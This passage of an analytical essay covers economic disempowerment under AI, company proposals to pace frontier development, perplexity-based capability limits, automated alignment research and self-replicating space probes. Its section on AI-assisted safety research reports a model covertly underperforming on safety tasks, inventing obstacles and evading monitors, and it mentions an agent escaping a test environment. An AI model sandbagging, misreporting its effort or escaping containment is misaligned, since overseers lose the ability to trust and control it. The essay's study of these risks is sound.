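One objection is that nobody knows whether machines would enjoy anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated conscious experience, and called it a "Disneyland with no children". Human children also learn much of what they value from the people who raise them, whereas the companies in Critch's production web have goals tuned for business success. Competition between machines would favour whatever multiplied fastest, whether or not it was worth having. Emulations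 would start with human memories and affections, but in Hanson's version of their economy there would be very few kinds of people, and most lives would be very short.

Moravec's view is a reason to care about machine minds if they turn out to have experiences, but not to hurry to create them. People could wait until they understood these successors better and still create them later, whereas a replacement that went wrong would be permanent. Even admirable successors would not justify harming people who are alive now and have not agreed to be replaced.

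### How people might keep their place

People can live on income from property as well as on wages. If an automated economy grew at a rate of 0.7 a year, within the range Binder calculates, and investors earned the same return, a household that spent $40,000 a year would need about $57,000 in shares. At a return of 5 per cent, which is more usual today, it would need $800,000. Fast growth would make it cheap to provide for everyone. But many households own less than $57,000, and they would need shares or payments from the state.

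Owning enough to live on would not preserve people's influence. A family that spent half the return on its assets each year would be 33 times richer after ten years, but the economy would be about 1,100 times larger, so the family's share would have fallen by 97 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Giving people shares outright would at least leave the state with less power over them than monthly payments would, although a state can seize shares too.

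The same arithmetic weakens the claim that competition would force countries to abandon their people. Suppose one country spends half of what it could invest on supporting its population at a fixed standard, while a rival invests everything. The first country grows more slowly at first, but supporting its people takes a shrinking share of its output. It ends up one doubling behind and falls no further back. That gap could still decide a war, since Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The pressure to neglect people would therefore be greatest in the early years, when supporting them takes the largest share of output.

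Political rights do not depend only on usefulness. Retired people can vote although few of them work or serve in the army, and enslaved people did essential work for centuries without any rights. Rights also depend on moral beliefs, courts and organised campaigns. But many of the campaigns that won rights relied on strikes and boycotts, and workers have a reason to protect pensioners' rights because they expect to grow old themselves. Full automation would take the bargaining power behind these protections away from almost everyone at once. People would not necessarily lose their rights when they stopped being useful, but no whole population has kept its rights for generations without anything to bargain with.

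AI might give people some of the leverage they would otherwise lack. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent individual people and could follow laws and deals too complicated for anyone to read. Such delegates could give people advisers as capable as the government's, which citizens of oil states have never had. The delegates would help only if they were loyal to the people they represented, and if those people could afford enough computing to match the other side.

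It is uncertain whether developers can ensure such loyalty. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better grading of AI's work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how reassuring it is that today's AI systems are mostly pleasant to deal with. Good behaviour from systems that people can still correct or switch off is some evidence of their character, but weaker evidence of how they would behave if they vastly outnumbered people and no longer had to cooperate.

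Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They regard most limits on AI's influence, such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, as stopgaps that would fail unless many countries adopted them together. Such agreements would be easier to win while employers and governments still needed people, and so would shares in the machines and constitutional protection for people's rights.

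## The case that people can set the pace

Agreements of that kind take years to negotiate, so people who want them have a reason to slow AI down first. Several leaders of AI companies now say this is possible, because the speed of development depends on decisions that people could make differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the danger depends heavily on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model that looks unsafe. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

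### Three futures and an option to pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, either because more computing and data don't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely, and expect large changes even if it happens. For example, in its first weeks of use on important software, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws, faster than people could repair them.

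In another future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Favaro and Clark think the world is probably heading towards this future, partly because Anthropic's engineers already produce several times as much code as they did two years ago. People would still limit the pace, and human review of all that code has already become a bottleneck.

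The last future is full recursive self-improvement, in which the supply of compute determines the pace. Misbehaviour that is rare in today's models could grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. Favaro and Clark also think the models might solve the problem themselves, or be wise enough to stop.

One proposal is to give the world the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. Leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would join such a pause. It could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would mainly change which company led.

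Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that developers train AI specifically to do research with people, from thinking of ideas to running experiments. They expect this to be both quicker and safer than building AI that improves itself. It may well be quicker while people still contribute something the models lack. Once people no longer do, a company that keeps them involved will fall behind one that does not, so the collaboration would need rules to protect it.

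### What the companies have proposed

Amodei wants a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and of development in general. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he would block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

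Under the proposed limit on self-improvement, a company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend.

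Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made their own proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

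The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These steps don't limit how capable a model may be, but auditors would help anyone who later wanted to enforce a limit.

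| Measure | What it restricts | Who would follow it | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Using a new model to build better ones | Anthropic | After 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same | All leading developers | After 60 to 90 days, or later |
| OpenAI's common limits | How capable a model may be | Companies that agree | When safeguards are good enough |
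| White House accord | Nothing about pace so far | Six companies | Not applicable |

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although his own company has called for the option to pause. The two positions are compatible only if a pause could become feasible later, once countries can check on one another.

### Measuring how capable a model is

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He believes that most of what AI can do comes from this ability.

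Developers first train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage is pretraining. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. The average over a text of N tokens is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

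Perplexity is e^L. At a loss of 0.7, it is about 2, so the model's uncertainty is on average equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects it to become harder to check whether such models are safe. He therefore wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they have, for example, a better way to find out what a model is doing than reading its written reasoning.

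Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken eleven months at the earlier rate and would take seven weeks at the recent one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code.

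Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but doubts that perplexity can serve as the main limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would reach a perplexity limit first, although it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

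OpenAI's data support him. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of the progress in that time.

Kaplan also objects that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, however capable the model is. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would probably miss some subtler ones.

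Comparing companies is difficult even when they are honest. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's software divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other's divides it into 160, the losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any such limit than they are. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would mostly solve this.

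Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models, and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. Those AIs could then probably build something more capable without crossing the pretraining limit.

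Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Measuring training compute alone would not be enough, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's law on advanced AI. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, since companies could adopt it now and correct it later. They would prefer the limit to cover research on better training methods too, because otherwise companies would accumulate unused improvements, and the first to break the agreement could make up much of the lost time very quickly.

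### How much time the measures buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. The model's median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. An AI model that starts training in January can use methods that nobody had worked out in November.

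Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every generation. If all leading developers had to wait 14 days before using each new model for research, no chain of successors could have more than 26 generations in a year. A 60-day wait would lower the maximum to six, and a 90-day wait to four. Such a rule would make little difference while new models arrive months apart, but it could prevent the last stage of an intelligence explosion, when the doubling times calculated earlier shrink to days.

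Lifland projects that a 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait assume that the rule covers even small improvements. Amodei's version of the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing many modest upgrades.

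The six-week delay may be worth more than two or three days, because it gives Anthropic six weeks to improve security and alignment, however little it postpones dangerous capabilities. The delay also shows that a company can slow down under competition. OpenAI did so in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Neither example shows that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

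### Would somebody else carry on?

Binder argues that some country would always proceed with an industrial explosion, because any that held back would soon be much weaker than those that went ahead. Davidson and MacAskill add that authoritarian states may have an edge in industry. A government that can override local objections and hold down consumption could build factories sooner than one that has to win elections. Slowing AI software but not industry might therefore shift the contest to industry, where those states are strongest.

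The argument is right about countries that see little danger in going ahead, but it is weaker for those that think AI might escape everyone's control, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each of two rivals values winning at 100, a joint pause at 70, coming second at 20 and an AI that nobody controls at 0. Let p be the chance that racing ends in loss of control.

- If the other side pauses, racing is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, so joining the pause is better when p is above 30 per cent.
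- If the other side races, an even contest is worth 60 × (1 − p) and holding back is worth 20 × (1 − p), so racing is better whatever the risk.

If p is below 30 per cent, both sides race. Above that, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sides pause and one where both race, and which one happens depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing. The numbers are invented, but this dependence explains why Anthropic puts so much weight on verification. An agreement could also fail because the sides disagree about the risk. A government that put p at 5 per cent would race even if it could verify everything.

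Verification is harder for software than for weapons because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many ordinary uses. Favaro and Clark point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can inspect one another, but the trust and institutions behind such agreements took decades to build. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its compute. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm such figures, especially in a country whose government does not want them confirmed.

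An industrial explosion would be easier to watch, since nobody can hide thousands of new mines, power stations and factories from satellites. Both kinds of explosion also depend on advanced chips, and only a few firms can perform each step in making them. Governments that control those firms could slow a country that refused to cooperate, at least until it built its own chip supply chain. This is part of Amodei's answer to the objection about China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei as arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

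That lead is short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause is between an eighth and a quarter of that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, several times longer than the lead. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

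If Lifland is right about how many years safety research will take, slowing down alone cannot be enough. Amodei's plan works only if the research goes much faster than Lifland estimates. Both governments have taken a small step towards cooperation by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Can AI help to make its successors safe?

Companies hope to speed up safety research by having AI do it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may have to do with AI that is cleverer than they are. The scoring scale ran from zero, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000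 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

A broader study from Anthropic followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can improve alignment when researchers can reliably measure the failure. Many of the most worrying failures have no reliable measure, because a model that hides its aims well would also score well.

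Without a score, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60 per cent of the pairs, or about 55, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Tossing a coin would match the labels on 46 pairs on average, and luck could plausibly account for much of the difference between that and the model's result.

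Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). With so few pairs, a small difference between models means little. It matters more that the newer models showed no clear improvement, because they had improved a great deal at other work. Experts also disagree fairly often about what makes a good proposal, so part of the difficulty is that nobody can define good judgement well enough to train models in it.

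A model might also hold back on safety research that it is able to do. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable, to test whether the description affected its performance. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as making AI more capable. The model's responses did not disclose that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

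The drop went together with ethical doubts on the model's part. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. So the result is weak evidence that the model was trying to protect future AI from human control, but much better evidence that a developer cannot assume a capable model will make a full effort. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which increased during reinforcement learning, and the company has not found the exact cause.

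OpenAI found the problem by comparing scores on matched tasks. A proposal for a new line of safety research has no matched version and no score, so it would be hard to tell whether a model was holding back or had poor judgement. People would have to check the work themselves, and a waiting period could give them time to do so before the model helped to build its successor. In 14 days they could repeat some experiments, but they could hardly settle whether a new theory of alignment was sound.

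## The case that production will spread into space

A 90-day waiting period, or even a pause of several decades, would make almost no difference to the longest-run scenarios, which cover thousands to billions of years. In these scenarios, self-replicating industry spreads from Earth, where material and sunlight are limited, to places with far more of both. Machines suit such journeys better than people because they can switch off for the trip and do not need air, food or company.

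### Probes that build probes

A replicating probe is a version of von Neumann's self-copying constructor that can travel through space. It flies to another star, lands on an asteroid, and builds copies of itself from the rock, using the star's light for power. The copies fly on to further stars and do the same, so the makers have to build only the first few probes.

The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that even ships carrying colonists could cross the galaxy quickly. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he calculated that the crossing would take 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, or about two million years if the colonists stopped to settle along the way. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, considered replicating probes instead of colonists and estimated that they would take up to 300 million years.

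If every probe made three copies, the 24th generation would number about 280 billion, more than the roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. Even in short hops, probes could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Suppose each probe flies five light years at a tenth of light speed and then takes 500 years to copy itself, as in a cautious design from 1980. Each hop then takes 550 years, and crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years takes 20,000 hops, or 11 million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

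Tipler concluded that we are alone, because a single older civilisation that built such probes would have filled the galaxy with them, and nobody has found one here. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) calculated that the solar system should contain at least 100 alien probes if at least 100,000 societies have existed, a tenth of them sent probes, and each mission reached at least 1 per cent of the stars. This result depends on the assumed number of societies, so it shows only that a solar system without alien probes is hard to reconcile with civilisations and probes both being common.

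Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. A copying error might produce probes that attacked their makers, or that kept multiplying until they had turned the galaxy's matter into more probes. This reply works only if every civilisation is prudent, because a single exception would be enough for Tipler's argument.

Sagan also said that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is too strong as a general rule, since a thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence of absence, but nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, finds relatively little scientific work on searching the solar system for artefacts, and a small, inactive probe on an asteroid would be easy to miss.

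### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation could reach other galaxies almost as easily as other stars. For energy they propose a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from the planet Mercury. Each new collector powers more mining, which supplies material for more collectors. They assume that:

- the project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
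- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the miners as useful power
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram
- turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years
- half of Mercury's material is suitable.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of its orbit, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

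These numbers are enough to reconstruct the loop. At Mercury's distance a square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, so it delivers 3 gigawatts to the miners. A tenth of that lifts 33 kilograms a second. If the miners sort the rock first and lift only the useful half, 33 kilograms makes 8.5 square metres of collector, which adds up to 269 square kilometres in a year. With A for the area of working collectors,

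growth of A per year = 269 × (A five years earlier)

| Years since the start | Working collectors (km²) | Useful material already removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | almost none |
| 10 | 1,300 | almost none |
| 15 | 910,000 | almost none |
| 20 | 410 million | 0.0003% |
| 25 | 140 billion | 0.09% |
| 30 | 39 trillion | 22% |
| 31.5 | 146 trillion | 100% |

In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, the process takes 31 years and 85 days. When the last material leaves Mercury, less than 1 per cent of the finished swarm's collectors are working, because the rest are still on their way into orbit.

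The collectors double about every seven and a half months but would double in less than a day without the five-year delay, so the delay matters far more than the efficiency of the mining. If each collector supported only a tenth as much mining, the job would take about 50 years.

Heat is a more serious problem. By year 30 the miners would receive about 10^23 watts. If the nine-tenths of that power not used for lifting became heat at Mercury's surface, the surface would have to be more than twice as hot as the Sun's to radiate it away. Even if the waste heat were only a tenth of the energy needed to pull the planet apart, a surface at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C) would take more than a thousand years to shed it. Builders could process rock in orbit or spread the rubble out to cool, but 31 years still looks far too short. Even a few thousand years, though, would be very short compared with the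 age of the galaxy.

### Launching to other galaxies

The finished swarm would power launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. They also calculate figures for a 500-tonne replicator, based on the cautious 1980 design. Most of a probe's launch mass is the rocket that slows it on arrival.

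| Rocket | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times are how long the swarm would have to collect energy. The fusion probes need 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The collectors would deliver a third of that power and the launchers would lose half of what they receive, so supplying the probes would take six hours.

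The paper describes its assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as its weakest. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so the paper assumes that 40 are sent to each galaxy to get one through. The number required rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much, the most distant galaxies would each need hundreds of trillions of probes. If the fission rocket achieved 50 per cent of its theoretical efficiency instead of the assumed 90, its launch mass would rise about a hundredfold.

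### Why the sky might look empty

If intergalactic travel requires so few resources, the absence of visitors is harder to explain. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) suggest that expanding civilisations exist but have not had time to get here. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there.

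The argument for "grabby" civilisations, which expand through space, begins with how early humanity seems to have appeared. Suppose evolution must get through n very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation. The chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations should appear much later than ours. Grabby civilisations would explain why ours appeared so early, because once they fill the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space.

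The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when such civilisations originate. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we don't see any. A civilisation that set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived, but at 90 per cent of light speed, for only about 110 million. They conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and could meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years.

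Those are very specific conclusions to draw from one planet's history and the absence of visible aliens. If planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life, humanity may not be early, and there is much less need for a deadline to explain when we appeared. The model is also discouraging for anyone who hopes both to find aliens and to spread through space. We should expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's history only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one, and in that case humanity's own chance of expanding would presumably be poor.

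Expansion might also be hard to notice. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects advanced civilisations to send small probes that repair themselves and make only a few copies. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. He infers from the apparent absence of such probes nearby that no old civilisation within reach developed the ability to send them. This inference is weaker if the probes are hard to notice, because some could be nearby without having been detected.

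### Copying errors and long journeys

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors would stop self-replicating probes before they became dangerous. Faults would build up over generations until the probes broke down, so each civilisation would be surrounded by only a small sphere of them.

This problem gets worse with more generations. If 1 per cent of copies introduce a fatal flaw, a line of 24 generations has a 79 per cent chance of surviving intact, but a line of 20,000 has practically none. For the longer line to have an even chance, no more than about one copy in 29,000 could introduce a fatal flaw. Sending probes directly to distant targets avoids most of the problem, since Armstrong and Sandberg's proposal needs only two or three generations.

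Tipler argued that engineers could guard against copying errors by making each probe check its copies and disable any that differed from the original. Wiley adds that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, and that a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. This gives some reason to think information can be copied reliably enough, but building a whole probe from rock offers many more opportunities for error than dividing a cell.

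*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. This answers Kowald's objection better than Sagan and Newman's, because selection among imperfect copies favours machines that reproduce well, whether or not they still follow instructions. The editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes one proposed safeguard, a counter that stops a line of probes after a set number of copies, like the limit on division in many human cells. Cancer cells sometimes get round that limit, so the editorial calls for several layers of protection.

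A probe must also survive the trip. Travelling five light years at a tenth of light speed takes 50 years, but reaching the furthest galaxies would take billions. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that if a probe can stay inert between stars, it can also do so between galaxies. This is a large extrapolation, because the probe's memory and machinery must work again on arrival.

### Keeping a swarm in orbit

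Collector swarms need upkeep. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates that if the collectors' orbits became random, the time before a typical collector hit another would be roughly

orbital period / share of the sky that the swarm covers

For a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, that is a year or less. Each collision produces fragments that destroy more collectors, so the whole swarm could soon turn to dust.

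Builders could postpone this by arranging the collectors in orderly, circular belts. But the planets' gravity would gradually distort the belts, and in many systems the collectors' orbits would cross within a few million years. Guidance systems could prevent collisions for as long as they had propellant and were maintained. Self-replicating repair machines could recycle the wreckage, but they would need fresh material to replace the finest dust, which sunlight would blow away. Lacki also wonders whether such machines might evolve to mine asteroids for themselves and stop maintaining the swarm.

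This matters more for interpreting searches for swarms than for launching probes. Astronomers who find no swarms have learned little about civilisations that built them and later died out. For launching probes, a swarm that lasted a few thousand years would be enough for most of the launches in the table.

### What physics permits and what people can build

Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with known physics than to show when, how or whether anyone could build it. They assume that people can eventually do anything nature does, and can automate any task they can do.

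| Requirement | Reason to think it possible | What people have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A replicator that lives on rock and sunlight | Plants grow from soil, air and sunlight | Designs, including a NASA study of a lunar factory |
| A swarm around the Sun | Satellites already orbit in large numbers | Satellites built on Earth |
| Flight at half the speed of light | No known law forbids it | Under 0.1% of light speed |
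| Machinery that restarts after millions of years | Some solid materials last that long | Spacecraft that work for decades |

Morris Jones (2017) complains in *Practical Von Neumann Machines and the Fermi Paradox* that the debate about alien probes generally ignores these engineering difficulties. Current plans are steps towards industry in space, but not yet towards replication. Ivliev reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a data-centre satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing power, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them. A million would provide about 120 gigawatts. Making parts on the Moon is only a long-range aim.

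### Staying home, levelling off or collapsing

A civilisation able to expand might choose not to. Sagan and Newman suggested that effectively immortal people would limit their numbers and avoid dangerous voyages, according to Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017). Ivliev summarises the astronomer Sergei Popov's argument that rational AI might see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. But Armstrong and Sandberg note that a single dissenting group could launch probes, and that a government might expand first to stop such groups or foreign rivals. Preventing all expansion would therefore require lasting control over everyone with the means to leave, and an AI powerful enough to exercise that control could also choose to expand.

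Civilisations that expanded into space could not keep growing exponentially. At a steady speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of travel time, so travel time must increase by 26 per cent for the volume to double. After a thousand years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. An economy that doubled every year would soon use up whatever was within reach.

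The machine population might then stabilise, with machines making copies only to replace those that wore out. Keeping it stable would require active control, because if each machine left 1.01 successors on average, the population would double in about 70 generations, and at 0.99 it would halve in about the same time. A stable population could last as long as its stars supplied energy, but whether it would be the worthy successor Moravec hoped for would depend on what the machines were like.

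Collapse is also possible. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum have proposed that civilisations which expand too quickly tend to exhaust their resources, leaving only those that grow slowly or not at all. Lacki describes a worse outcome, in which a civilisation removes the planets around each star to protect its swarms from the planets' gravity. If the swarms later failed, life would have no planets on which to start again.

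## How much AI research is automated, and do the gains compound?

Nobody has built the machines that expansion into space would need, but AI already does part of the work of developing AI, so researchers can watch the early stages of the software loop. In 2026 AI companies published a good deal about how much of this work AI does, but much less about whether each generation of models now speeds up work on the next.

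### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic released the figures in this table in June 2026.

| Measure | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's products and systems that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% | Counts lines, however important or trivial |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | "Almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity |
| Output with AI compared with none, median estimate of 130 research staff, March 2026 | 4 times | Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower |
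| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |
| Claude's next step better than the researcher's | 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic chose cases where the researcher had gone off course |
| Gap closed in the safety research experiment described earlier | 97%, against 23% for two people | People chose the problem and the scoring |

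The 64 per cent covers only moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a good one, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers go wrong in one decision out of ten, Claude would have the better idea about 24 per cent of the time overall. That makes it worth consulting but not ready to take over the decisions. The trend is more informative, since Anthropic's best model in November 2025 scored 51 per cent on the wrong-turn cases.

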